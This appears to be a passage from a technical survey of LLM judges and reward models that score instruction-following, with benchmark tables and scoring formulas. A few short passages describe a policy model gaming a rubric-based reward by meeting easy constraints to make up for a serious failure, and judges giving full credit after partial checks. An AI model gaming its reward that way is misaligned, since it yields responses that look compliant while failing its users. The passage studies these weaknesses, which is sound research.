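Differences in how the two teams ran the test probably explain why GPT-5-mini appeared to be twice as good a judge as GPT-5.4, a newer and larger model. Wen and colleagues compared responses in pairs, left reasoning at its default setting, and used a prompt that put instruction-following first. The original rating prompt lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, but doesn't mention constraints.

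Ties also lowered the single-rating scores. Across all the domains Lail and Markham tested, GPT-5.4 had a tie for first place on 20.4% of items with one rating and on 4.5% with eight. With one rating, GPT-5.4's score changed little when the sentence was added, going from 34.0% to 32.1%. With eight ratings, the sentence raised GPT-5.4's score by four points and Sonnet's by seven. Most scores in the table have a margin of error of seven or eight points, so these smaller differences are uncertain.

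In *Beyond Rubrics*, Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) show how much a prompt can change the result. They used 100 of the 160 items, with the correct answers, to develop a set of judging instructions that they call a skill. The judge got the same skill for every item rather than a checklist for each request. On the remaining 60 items, the skill raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 45.0% to 76.1% and Qwen3 8B from 30.0% to 42.8%.

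Some of that gain may be specific to the benchmark, because examples with answers show that the added constraint always decides the winner. But the skill did not change DeepSeek's weights, so the model must already have been able to detect many of the violations it missed with the plain prompt. It either did not check for them or counted them too little.

Generative reward models do badly on this test. On the same 60 items with no skill, Yue and colleagues measured 35.0% for the 32-billion-parameter Reward Reasoning Model (RRM) and 20.6% for the 7-billion-parameter version. Two 7-billion-parameter versions of RM-R1 scored 36.7% and 21.7%. The standard error on so few items is about six points, so none of these four scores is clearly above guessing. *VERA* reports similar results for Qwen3 models trained as judges. After ordinary fine-tuning on judging data, the 8-billion-parameter model scored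 30.8% and the 14-billion-parameter model scored 30.3%. The paper's own continued-training method raised the smaller model's score to 35.0%.

### IF-RewardBench: ordering partly obedient responses

A correct response in *RewardBench 2* obeys its one added constraint. But a policy model being trained on difficult instructions may write eight responses that each break at least one constraint, and the reward model must still rank them. Wen and colleagues built *IF-RewardBench* to test this. It has 842 instructions, averaging 5.4 constraints each, and 6,011 responses from 16 models.

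One of the 16 models wrote eight responses to each instruction. The researchers checked the constraints with a benchmark program where one existed. Otherwise, two students separately judged every constraint, and a third person inspected their work and resolved disagreements. The researchers then used the dominance rule described earlier to turn these verdicts into preferences.

These preferences form a graph in which each response is a point and an arrow runs from the loser to the winner of each comparison. An example is the earlier lamp instruction with its four responses and a new one, Response E, which is formal but has four sentences and omits the price.

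| Response | Three sentences | States the price | Avoids "affordable" | Formal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| B | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| D | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| E | No | No | Yes | Yes |

B beats the other four, and C beats E. The other five pairs have no arrow, because each response meets a constraint that the other breaks. The real graphs are about as dense, with 10.9 preferences on average among 7.1 responses, which make about 22 pairs. (The researchers removed responses that had no arrows.)

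Suppose a judge ranks the notices A, B, C, D, E, getting four of the five preferences right and one wrong. Its Kendall correlation is (4 − 1)/5, or 0.6. On a *RewardBench 2* item containing A, B, C and D, the same ranking would score zero because B is not first. With the graph, a judge therefore gets credit for ranking bad responses above worse ones, but it also faces harder comparisons between two flawed responses.

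Judges cannot do well on this benchmark by favouring length. The winner is the longer response in 49% of the pairs.

The next table gives Wen and colleagues' 2026 results on both benchmarks, ordered by size. The last column is the average Kendall correlation (τ-b) for overall judgements.

| Parameters | Judge | Design | RewardBench 2 (%) | IF-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed | Gemini 3 Flash | Prompted | 79.4 | 0.513 |
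| Undisclosed | GPT-5-mini | Prompted | 71.3 | 0.456 |
| 671B | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Prompted | 68.1 | 0.288 |
| 360B | GLM-4.6 | Prompted | 51.3 | 0.270 |
| 106B | GLM-4.5-Air | Prompted | 50.6 | 0.148 |
| 72B | Qwen 2.5 72B | Prompted | 41.9 | 0.048 |
| 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | Prompted | 38.1 | 0.054 |
| 70B | Malik and colleagues' Llama 3.1 70B | Scalar | 38.8 | 0.124 |
| 32B | QwQ-32B | Prompted | 53.1 | 0.178 |
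| 32B | Qwen-3-32B | Prompted | 38.1 | 0.129 |
| 32B | RRM | Generative | – | 0.072 |
| 32B | RM-R1 | Generative | – | 0.052 |
| 8B | Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | Scalar | 64.4 | 0.133 |
| 8B | Qwen-3-8B | Prompted | 40.0 | 0.097 |
| 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Prompted | 33.1 | 0.000 |

Gemini 3 Flash ordered roughly 76% of the pairs correctly, DeepSeek-V3.2 64% and Skywork 57%. RRM and RM-R1 ordered about 53% correctly, barely better than guessing. Gemini's correlation was somewhat higher with a checklist, at 0.572.

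### Longer conversations and system prompts

*IF-RewardBench* contains 393 single requests, 202 conversations of several turns, and 247 instructions with a system prompt, in which a developer sets rules for the whole conversation. The best prompted judges did clearly worse on the multi-turn and system-prompt instructions than on the single requests.

The drop on system prompts comes from 50 of the 247 instructions, which are taken from IHEval, a benchmark in which the system prompt and the user often make conflicting demands. When they conflict, the correct response follows the system prompt. In the table below, the "conflict" column gives each judge's correlation on those 50 instructions. The last column is an estimate for the other 197, calculated from the two columns before it on the assumption that every instruction counts equally.

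| Judge | Single request | Several turns | System prompt, all | Conflict | System prompt, rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.589 | 0.460 | 0.489 | 0.161 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.521 | 0.438 | 0.410 | 0.211 | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.397 | 0.257 | 0.208 | −0.474 | 0.38 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.189 | 0.163 | 0.035 | −0.454 | 0.16 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | 0.153 | 0.205 | 0.039 | −0.489 | 0.17 |
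| RRM 32B | 0.144 | 0.069 | 0.004 | −0.459 | 0.12 |
| RM-R1 32B | 0.114 | 0.075 | −0.032 | −0.386 | 0.06 |

Most judges do nearly as well with system prompts as with single requests when the conflict cases are excluded. On the conflict cases, five of the seven judges choose the wrong response most of the time. DeepSeek's correlation of −0.474 means that it ordered only about a quarter of those pairs correctly.

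In one conflict case, the system prompt requires three bullet points marked with asterisks, four sections, and at least two words in capitals. The user asks for a blog post with five bullet points marked with dashes, two sections, and no words in capitals. Gemini 3 Flash correctly listed every conflict between the two sets of rules but chose the response that obeyed the user. It either did not know or did not apply the convention that system prompts take priority. That seems easier to fix than an inability to count bullet points, since the judging prompt could include the convention.

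*Skill-RM* (2026) also gives its judge written evaluation procedures. On the same benchmark, it scored lower than Gemini 3 Flash on system prompts, which the paper identifies as the main remaining gap.

The drop in correlation on multi-turn conversations is harder to explain, and it did not affect every design. Correlation fell from 0.589 to 0.460 for Gemini, but rose from 0.153 to 0.205 for Skywork and from 0.109 to 0.208 for Malik and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter scalar model. On these conversations, both scalar models did better than Qwen-3-32B and QwQ-32B but much worse than Gemini.

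### The effects of size and generation

Prompted judges lead scalar models in the 2026 scores from *IF-RewardBench* but not in the 2025 scores from *RewardBench 2*, mainly because Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 are better judges than the models of early 2025. The change of test matters less, because the two benchmarks rank judges similarly. Of the 105 possible pairs among Wen and colleagues' 15 judges, 91 are in the same order on both benchmarks, and the top three judges are the same.

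They are also far larger than the dedicated reward models, at least where sizes are public. DeepSeek-V3.2 has 671 billion parameters, more than 80 times as many as Skywork's best model. No one has published results for a scalar model of that size trained on Skywork's data, so we can't tell from the table how much of DeepSeek's lead comes from being a prompted judge rather than from its size.

Larger models clearly do better within a single scalar recipe. Liu and colleagues trained Skywork models on Qwen3 bases from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and their averages across all of *RewardBench 2* rose steadily from 61.3% to 78.2%. For prompted judges, a newer model generation can matter more than size. Qwen-3-8B had twice the correlation of Qwen 2.5 72B on *IF-RewardBench*, with a ninth of the parameters. But both correlations were low, and the two models scored about the same on *RewardBench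 2*.

The fairest comparisons of design use models of similar size and family:

- At 8 billion parameters, the Skywork model and one prompted judge share the same base, Llama 3.1 8B. The scalar model was much better on both benchmarks (64.4% against 33.1%, and 0.133 against 0.000).
- At 70 billion, a scalar model built on Llama 3.1 scored about the same as prompted Llama 3.3 on *RewardBench 2* but higher on *IF-RewardBench* (0.124 against 0.054).
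- At 32 billion, both prompted judges beat both generative reward models on *IF-RewardBench*. Qwen-3-32B had a correlation of 0.129, compared with 0.072 for RRM and 0.052 for RM-R1.

The first comparison favours Skywork's whole recipe, including its 26 million curated pairs, not just its scalar output. The third comparison is also unfair to the generative models, because they start from the older Qwen 2.5 generation. Prompted Qwen 2.5 72B had a correlation of only 0.048, so RRM and RM-R1 did about as well as a much larger general model from their own generation. Their training on preference pairs still seems to have given them little skill with constraints, though neither was trained mainly for that.

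Qwen-3-32B (0.129) and Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model (0.133) are effectively tied. Wen and colleagues don't give margins of error, but if correlations varied between instructions with a standard deviation of 0.6, each average would have a standard error of about 0.02, which is larger than the 0.004 gap between the models.

### Why Skywork does less well on the second test

The overall order of judges is similar on both benchmarks, but Skywork falls from fourth place on *RewardBench 2* to seventh on *IF-RewardBench*, below GLM-4.6, QwQ-32B and GLM-4.5-Air, which it had beaten by 11 to 14 points. Its accuracy on individual pairs falls too. On *RewardBench 2*, it put the correct response first in 64% of four-response items, so it must have ordered between 64% and 88% of the pairs correctly, depending on how badly it failed on the other items. On *IF-RewardBench*, it ordered only about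 57% correctly.

Chance may explain part of the change in rank. The 11-point lead over QwQ-32B on *RewardBench 2* is about twice its standard error, and the difference between Skywork and GLM-4.5-Air on *IF-RewardBench* (0.133 versus 0.148) is easily small enough to be noise. Chance is unlikely to explain the result for GLM-4.6, whose correlation was twice Skywork's.

The types of constraint are another likely reason. *RewardBench 2* uses only constraints that a program can check, while *IF-RewardBench* adds constraints on style, role-play and choosing between conditional branches. A scalar model might learn from its training pairs to recognise common formatting failures without learning to judge whether a response sounds like Churchill near the end of the Second World War, an example from *IF-RewardBench*. Testing this would require separate overall-judgement scores for hard and soft constraints.

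*From Coarse to Fine* (2026) offers some indirect support. It tests how well judges detect whether a piece of writing meets detailed requirements, and reports correlations on a scale up to 100. Prompted Qwen 2.5 7B scored 85.4, ahead of the Skywork models built on Qwen3 8B (82.5) and Llama 3.1 8B (75.4). The Llama version's 16-point lead over the Qwen3 version on the constraints in *RewardBench 2* did not carry over to writing requirements.

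The responses in *IF-RewardBench* also differ less from one another. Two responses may both meet four of five constraints and differ only on the fifth, or both may break one constraint while one also breaks another. The models that wrote them include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Wen and colleagues found that judges did worse on responses from stronger models and on instructions with more constraints. All of this makes the test harder for every judge, but the similarity between responses could lower a scalar model's accuracy more, since near-identical responses may have similar hidden states.

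Skywork scored 62.8% on a third set of 444 pairs, which GPT-4o helped to create. GLM-4.6 (61.7%), QwQ-32B (63.7%) and GLM-4.5-Air (64.0%) scored about the same. Skywork's high rank on *RewardBench 2* therefore looks like the exception, and a developer who used that benchmark alone to choose a reward model would probably overestimate how well Skywork judges other constraints.

A small dedicated model can still do well when its training matches the task. In *From Coarse to Fine*, a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained for writing requirements scored 94.6, compared with 93.6 for prompted Qwen 2.5 72B and 95.7 for human annotators. The same team built the model and the test, so the score may not hold for requirements written by others.

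## Checking a response one constraint at a time

A judge that compares whole responses must find the constraints in the instruction, check each one, and decide how much each failure matters. With a checklist, the judge only does the checking, because the list already names the constraints and a formula combines the verdicts. Wen and colleagues tested 12 judges both ways on *IF-RewardBench*, and all 12 ranked responses better on average with a checklist. Judges still missed many violations, and none of those tested ranked responses as well as people did. In nearly all the tests below, people had written or checked the list, so the results assume a correct list.

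### From verdicts to a score

The lamp instruction gives a checklist of four questions:

1. Does the notice have exactly three sentences?
2. Does it state the price?
3. Does it avoid the word "affordable"?
4. Is its tone formal?

A program can answer questions 1 to 3, and a judge can answer question 4.

The next step is to turn the answers into one score. If $s_i$ is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, and $w_i$ is the weight of constraint $i$, the weighted mean is

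$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

With equal weights, the score is the share of constraints the response meets. An all-or-nothing score is 1 if the response meets every constraint and 0 otherwise. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) treats these as the two options for scoring instruction-following.

The table applies all three scores to the five lamp notices. The weights are 4 for the sentence count, 2 for the price, and 1 each for the word and the tone. These weights might suit a shop with room for exactly three sentences.

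| Response | Constraints broken | Share met | Weighted mean | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Forbidden word | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0 |
| B | None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | Sentence count | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
| D | Price, tone | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0 |
| E | Sentence count, price | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |

With these weights, D ranks above C, as this shop would want, but someone has to choose the weights for every instruction. *IF-RewardBench* can't show which weights are best, because its dominance rule keeps only pairs that rank the same way under any positive weights.

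A weighted mean also lets a response make up for a serious failure by meeting easy constraints. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) warns that a policy model can learn to do this during training. One remedy is to group constraints that must all hold and score the group as one item. If the shop grouped the sentence count with the price, C would get no credit for stating the price in a notice that is too long. The same paper describes penalty items with negative weights, which leave the denominator unchanged and can't take the score below zero. If using the word "affordable" carried a penalty of −1 and the other three constraints each had a weight of 1, A would score (3 − 1)/3, or 0.67.

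Ties are common whichever formula a developer picks. The all-or-nothing score is the same for A, C, D and E, and it gives GRPO no training signal when every response in a group breaks at least one constraint. A developer could replace each yes or no with the judge's probability of a yes, so that a response with a 97% chance of a formal tone scores higher than one with a 90% chance. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) argues that this helps less than it should, because confident judges give probabilities close to 0 or 1, which makes the score close to a count of yeses.

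Only a training run can show which formula works best as a reward. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 4 Maverick with each formula as the reward and measured how often the model's responses met every constraint. The all-or-nothing reward gave 58.1%, and rewarding the share of constraints met gave 53.6%. The paper reports 55.7% for an equal mix of the two, but its three category scores for the mix average 52.8%. The test gives no partial credit, so it favours the all-or-nothing reward.

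### How single errors add up

A judge that is usually right about each constraint will still often make at least one mistake on a long list. If each verdict is right 90% of the time and errors are independent, every verdict on a five-item list is right with probability $0.9^5$, or 59%. For ten items, about the average for the system-prompt instructions in *AdvancedIF*, the probability is 35%. To get a whole five-item list right 90% of the time, a judge would need 98% accuracy on each verdict.

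Real errors are probably not independent. A judge that misreads one paragraph may get two related constraints wrong, which concentrates the errors in fewer responses and leaves more responses with every constraint judged correctly.

Ranking is less sensitive to wrong verdicts than this. Suppose a judge gets each verdict wrong 10% of the time, at random, and a program ranks lamp notices A and B by the share of constraints the judge marks as met. B then scores higher 68% of the time, the two tie 26% of the time, and A scores higher 6% of the time.

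Missed violations do more harm. Suppose instead that the judge correctly passes 98% of the constraints a response follows but catches only half of the violations. If three quarters of constraints are followed, the judge is still 86% accurate, but B now scores higher only 49% of the time, and the two responses tie 47% of the time. Current judges' verdicts are closer to this second case.

### Letting a program check what it can

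A program makes no counting mistakes, so the obvious step is to give it the constraints it can check. Peng and colleagues built VerIF to do this. It works as follows:

1. A language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, writes a short Python program for each constraint on length, format or keywords.
2. During scoring, the programs run on the response. The program score is 1 if the response passes all of them and 0 otherwise.
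3. QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length, reads all the other constraints together and decides whether the response meets every one. The judge score is also 1 or 0.
4. The final score is the average of the two.

The researchers checked the generated programs by hand and found almost no errors. For the lamp notices, B scores 1, D scores 0, and the other three score 0.5. The score has only three possible values, so C and E get the same one, although E breaks one more constraint. Multiplying the two scores instead of averaging them would give the all-or-nothing score.

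In 2025, Peng and colleagues compared the combination with its parts on preference pairs created partly with GPT-4o. Some losing responses broke only hard constraints, and others only soft ones.

| Checker | Only hard constraints broken (%) | Only soft constraints broken (%) | All pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | 60.6 | 13.2 | 48.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 31.5 | 48.1 | 37.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 19.7 | 45.3 | 28.6 |
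| Programs and QwQ-32B | 61.3 | 48.1 | 58.1 |

Several of these scores look very low given that guessing would get 50% on pairs, probably because ties counted as errors. For instance, programs give the same score to two responses that differ only in tone. The rows can be compared with each other, but not with pairwise accuracies from other tests.

Adding programs raised QwQ's accuracy from 31.5% to 61.3% when only hard constraints were involved. However, about 78% of the constraints in the team's training data were soft, so the judge still did most of the checking. QwQ was also slow, taking about three minutes to score a batch of 512 responses on eight H800 GPUs, or roughly 80% of the time for each training step.

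Programs have trouble checking a constraint that applies to only part of a response, as with the ten titles of no more than eight words each. In *IF-CRITIC* (Wen, Niu et al., 2025), a language model finds the relevant passages, a script measures them, and a second language model uses the measurements to revise its verdict. The researchers used this method to clean the training data for their own judge. Without this step, the judge's average F1 fell by 0.03 to 0.07 on four test sets, a larger average drop than from leaving out any other single filter.

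### What a checklist adds to ranking

In the checklist tests on *IF-RewardBench*, the judge read one response with the full list of constraints and answered yes or no for each. The share of constraints met determined the response's rank. The table compares the 2026 results with the overall judgements reported earlier. The first two columns of figures show Kendall correlations (τ-b), and the last shows F1 for detecting violations, based on the checklist verdicts.

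| Judge | Overall judgement | Checklist | F1 on violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | – | 0.755 | 0.744 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 0.609 | 0.681 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.513 | 0.572 | 0.660 |
| GPT-5.1 | – | 0.525 | 0.610 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.456 | 0.519 | 0.628 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.270 | 0.422 | 0.531 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.288 | 0.395 | 0.496 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.178 | 0.356 | 0.455 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.129 | 0.285 | 0.336 |
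| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.054 | 0.238 | 0.335 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.048 | 0.181 | 0.251 |

The human score comes from annotators who did not help build the benchmark. It is well below 1 because people also disagree about some constraints, so a judge that scored 0.755 would be about as good as a careful person.

The checklist method scores each response separately, while the overall judgements compare responses in pairs. Scoring separately takes fewer calls and may account for some of the improvement.

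The improvement is very uneven across types of instruction. This table gives the change in correlation when the judge used a checklist.

| Judge | Single request | Several turns | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.028 | +0.139 | +0.066 |
| GPT-5-mini | +0.002 | +0.072 | +0.113 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −0.038 | +0.155 | +0.207 |
| GLM-4.6 | +0.070 | +0.165 | +0.220 |
| QwQ-32B | +0.055 | +0.155 | +0.326 |

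On single requests, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek gained nothing from the list, presumably because they can find the constraints in one message without it. The published averages count the three types equally, although single requests make up nearly half the benchmark. Weighting by the number of instructions cuts Gemini's overall gain from 0.059 to 0.040.

In longer conversations, the judge must also work out which constraints still apply. The annotators had already done this for the checklist by deleting constraints that a later message had replaced. Where the system prompt and the user disagreed, the list contained only the system prompt's rules, so a judge using it could no longer side with the user by mistake. In the earlier blog-post case, the list included the system prompt's requirement of three bullet points but not the user's request for five. Removing these conflicts probably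 accounts for most of Gemini's gain on system prompts, because without them its overall judgements had an estimated correlation of 0.57, about the same as its 0.555 with a checklist on all system-prompt instructions.

The remaining errors are mostly missed violations. Gemini 3 Pro had an F1 of 0.909 on followed constraints but 0.681 on violations, and DeepSeek-V3.2 had 0.882 and 0.496.

Repeating the check and taking the majority verdict helps a little. GLM-4.6's correlation rose from 0.422 to 0.484 when it checked each list five times, but seven or nine checks brought no further gain. Qwen-3-32B gained only about 0.01. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) also found steady but diminishing gains from voting on research and coding tasks.

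### Constraints that judges disagree about

Many constraints are easy to check, and a benchmark full of them would make every judge look good. Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRICEVAL*, concentrated on the difficult ones. They took 20,685 constraints that people had written or checked from existing benchmarks, and had nine open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters write the responses. Language models then produced the labels in three stages:

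1. Four judges (DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) checked each response against its whole list. The researchers discarded every constraint on which all four agreed.
2. The same judges checked each remaining constraint separately and gave reasons. If all four now agreed, the item went into the easy set with their verdict as its label.
3. For the rest, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 read the four judges' reasons and gave their own verdicts. If these two agreed, the item went into the hard set. If not, the researchers dropped it.

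This left 3,486 verdicts to test, 2,034 of them easy and 1,452 hard. Even the easy set is harder than a normal sample, since it excludes every constraint that all four judges agreed on the first time.

The labels are mostly accurate. People agreed with 85.0% of a random sample of 160. On 506 other items with human labels, the four judges were right 96.6% of the time when they all agreed, and the method used to label the hard set was right 85.4% of the time when they disagreed. If about one in seven labels in the hard set is wrong, a perfect judge would score only around 85% on it.

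The scores below are balanced accuracy, so guessing gets 50%. Pan and colleagues published them in 2026.

| Judge | Easy (%) | Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | – | 84.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 83.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | – | 79.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.6 | 75.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | – | 72.3 |
| o3-mini | 87.2 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3 235B | 89.9 | 63.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | – | 63.1 |
| GPT-4o | 84.4 | 56.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 55.7 |
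| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.9 | – |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 65.2 | – |

The labeling method distorts some of these results. An item has a hard label only if o3 agreed with that label, so o3's score partly measures whether o3 gives the same answer twice. Gemini 3 Pro's 83.0% is more convincing because that model did not label any items.

GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 have the opposite problem. The first four judges disagreed on every hard item, so between one and three of them were wrong each time. The four judges' average accuracy on the hard set at that stage was therefore between 25% and 75%, however good they are on other constraints. GPT-4o, which many instruction-following benchmarks have used as their judge, was not among the four, so its fall from 84.4% to 56.0% is better evidence that these constraints are hard.

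### One call per constraint or one for the whole list

A judge can check all the constraints in one pass or get a separate prompt for each. Pan and colleagues compared the two methods on a sample of their items, with the judge explaining each verdict.

| Judge | Method | Easy (%) | Hard (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Separate calls | 95.7 | 63.2 | 82.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | One pass | 79.8 | 59.0 | 70.4 |
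| Qwen 2.5 32B | Separate calls | 88.0 | 62.8 | 77.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | One pass | 77.2 | 57.6 | 69.9 |

They conclude that separate calls are clearly more accurate. This makes sense, because a judge with one question to answer is less likely to skip a constraint or mix up two of them. The size of the gain is doubtful, though, because the easy set consists of items on which the four judges disagreed in one pass and agreed in separate calls. GPT-4.1 was one of the four, so the easy labels all match its own separate verdicts, and its 95.7% mostly reflects how consistently it repeats them. It gained only four points on the hard set. Qwen, which was not used to make the labels, gained 11 points on the easy items and five on the hard ones, but the way the easy items were selected still favours separate calls.

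*IF-CRITIC* compares the methods on ordinary constraints, with labels from people or programs, and finds much smaller differences. Each method's score is the average of its F1 on followed constraints and its F1 on violations, over four test sets.

| Judge | Separate calls | One pass |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.857 | 0.855 |
| o4-mini | 0.832 | 0.849 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.796 | 0.815 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.792 | 0.801 |
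| GPT-4.1 | 0.794 | 0.771 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.736 | 0.712 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.668 | 0.641 |

Checking each constraint in a separate call helped GPT-4.1, Llama and Qwen by two or three points. o4-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, which reason at length before answering, did slightly better when they checked all the constraints in one call. Wen and colleagues suggest that such models can use the rest of the list to understand each constraint.

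Instructions in *IF-RewardBench* have 5.4 constraints on average, so checking each one separately for a group of eight responses takes about 43 prompts instead of eight. The extra prompts don't seem worthwhile for a judge that reasons at length. For other judges, separate checks bring a modest gain on ordinary constraints and perhaps a larger one on disputed ones.

The method also affects how much judges differ. Pan and colleagues had three judges score the same responses from Qwen 2.5 7B. In one pass with no explanations, GPT-5.1 scored the responses at 55% of constraints met, while GPT-4o scored them at 80%. With separate calls and explanations, the three judges' scores ranged from 62% to 74%. A developer who switched judges halfway through a project could easily mistake such a difference for an improvement in the model.

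#### Training a model to check lists

Training can make a small model good at checking every constraint in one pass. *IF-CRITIC*, a generative reward model built on Qwen 2.5 14B, reads a response with the whole checklist and writes a short explanation and a verdict for each constraint. DeepSeek-R1 wrote its training examples, and the researchers kept only verdicts on which at least 75% of the remaining samples agreed. They then trained the model with DPO on pairs of critiques that differed only where a verdict was wrong, so that it learned from the mistake and not from incidental changes in wording.

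The finished judge averaged 0.866, just above Gemini 3 Pro. On the one test set whose labels came from programs, it did worse than o4-mini, with an F1 on violations of 0.844 compared with 0.900 for o4-mini in one pass.

The trained judge picked the better of two responses 88% to 98% of the time, while RRM and RM-R1 did so 53% to 77% of the time. The comparison favors the trained judge because the researchers removed every pair it rated as a tie. The gap is still large, which suggests that RRM and RM-R1 judge constraints badly because of what they were trained on, not because they are generative.

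He and colleagues got a similar result with verdicts from human experts. With prompting alone, Llama 4 Maverick agreed with the experts at an F1 of 0.515. Fine-tuning on the experts' verdicts and explanations raised this to 0.656. Reinforcement learning, with the share of matching verdicts as the reward, then raised it to 0.728, close to o3-mini's 0.723.

### Partly met constraints and unstable verdicts

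A yes/no question is hard to answer when a response meets only part of a constraint. One *AdvancedIF* checklist requires trail names in headers that are bold, italic and underlined. The response made them bold only. The expert marked the constraint as failed, but a lenient judge might well have passed it.

*MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) gives such cases their own label. The benchmark has 141 instructions with 653 constraints. Qwen3 4B wrote the responses, and people labelled each constraint yes, partial or no. A typical instruction asks for two grammatical sentences without the letter "e". The response has two grammatical sentences, but the second contains "near", "lone" and "tree", so the labels are yes for the number of sentences, no for avoiding "e" and yes for grammar.

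Judges were worst at the partial cases, which they labelled yes more often than partial. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same mistake, in which a judge gives full credit for a requirement with several parts after checking only some of them. If the shop had asked for a notice that mentions both the oak and the dimmable light, a judge making this mistake would pass one that mentions only the oak. Splitting the constraint into two questions would avoid the problem but make the list longer.

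Accuracy on this benchmark is easy to misread because 555 of the 653 labels are "yes", so a program that always answered "yes" would score 85.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate judge, scored 85.8%, about five more correct verdicts than that program. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 scored below 85.0%.

These judges still have some value. Macro-F1 averages the F1 of the three labels, so the rare labels count as much as the common one. The program that always outputs "yes" scores 0.31, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores 0.64. Sonnet finds many of the violations, but it also marks down some constraints that the response met. With only 65 "no" labels and 33 "partial" ones, the differences between the better judges are uncertain.

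Lee and colleagues also measured whether verdicts stay the same when they should:

- They gave each judge the same prompt five times with random sampling, and counted how often two of the runs disagreed about a constraint.
- They changed the prompt without changing its meaning, by reordering the constraints, formatting the list differently or moving the sections around.
- They reworded or rearranged the response in ways that left every label correct, and people checked that this was so.

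They switched sampling off for the tests with changed prompts and responses, so that chance would not affect the result. The table, from early 2026, shows the percentage of verdicts that changed in each test. Gemini, Sonnet and GPT-5.2 had built-in reasoning switched on.

| Judge | Accuracy (%) | Macro-F1 | Same prompt | Changed prompt | Changed response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 85.0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
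| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8 | 0.60 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 85.3 | 0.53 | 12.8 | 6.3 | 3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.8 | 0.64 | 2.5 | 6.2 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.2 | 0.59 | 1.6 | 5.7 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.9 | 0.62 | 7.4 | 8.6 | 7.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.0 | 0.44 | 18.1 | 10.5 | 4.5 |

The two small open models were much less stable than the others when the same prompt was repeated. Llama's answers differed across five runs for 35% of the constraints. It also often returned output that a program could not read, and counting those failures raises its rate for changed prompts from 10.5% to 27.6%.

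For Sonnet and Haiku, rearranging the prompt changed more verdicts than random sampling did. Taking a vote over repeated runs of the same prompt would not reveal these errors. Varying the order of the constraints between runs might reveal them, but Lee and colleagues did not test this.

A stable judge is not necessarily accurate. Haiku's verdicts changed least when the same check was repeated, but it was not the best at finding violations, and a judge that always said yes would be perfectly stable. Changing the prompt or the response corrected wrong verdicts about as often as it made correct ones wrong.

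### Which constraints judges get wrong

Older judges are poor at counting, as Peng and colleagues found, but newer ones have improved. In the 2026 results from *IF-RewardBench*, judges did better on numerical and format constraints than on most others. They did worst on style and situation constraints, such as writing as Churchill, and also fell furthest behind people on these.

*RUBRICEVAL* shows the same change within one test. The table gives plain accuracy for some of its constraint types.

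| Constraint type | GPT-4o (%) | Qwen3 235B (%) | o3-mini (%) | gpt-oss-120b (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number or length | 68.7 | 78.6 | 88.6 | 86.6 |
| Order of items | 61.3 | 80.0 | 89.3 | 94.7 |
| Format and structure | 66.8 | 75.9 | 84.9 | 86.1 |
| Content to include | 72.3 | 77.1 | 80.6 | 86.8 |
| Staying on topic | 72.9 | 72.9 | 78.4 | 83.5 |
| Quality | 72.5 | 74.8 | 75.2 | 83.2 |
| Completing the task | 66.3 | 73.5 | 72.4 | 86.6 |
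| Style and tone | 79.0 | 79.4 | 79.0 | 87.0 |
| Role or persona | 72.0 | 71.1 | 77.6 | 81.6 |
| All types | 71.2 | 77.5 | 81.4 | 86.2 |

GPT-4o was worst at checking the order of items, such as whether a list runs from oldest to newest, and it was less accurate than its own average on numbers and format. Numbers and order were among the easiest constraints for o3-mini to check. Program checks are therefore likely to help most when the judge is an older or weaker model, but they take less compute than any judge.

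Every judge except GPT-4o scored four to six points below the average on roles and personas. For the three newer models, judging whether a response stayed on topic or met a standard of quality was also harder than average. Tone was not especially hard to judge, so the formal tone in the lamp instruction is a fairly easy soft constraint to check.

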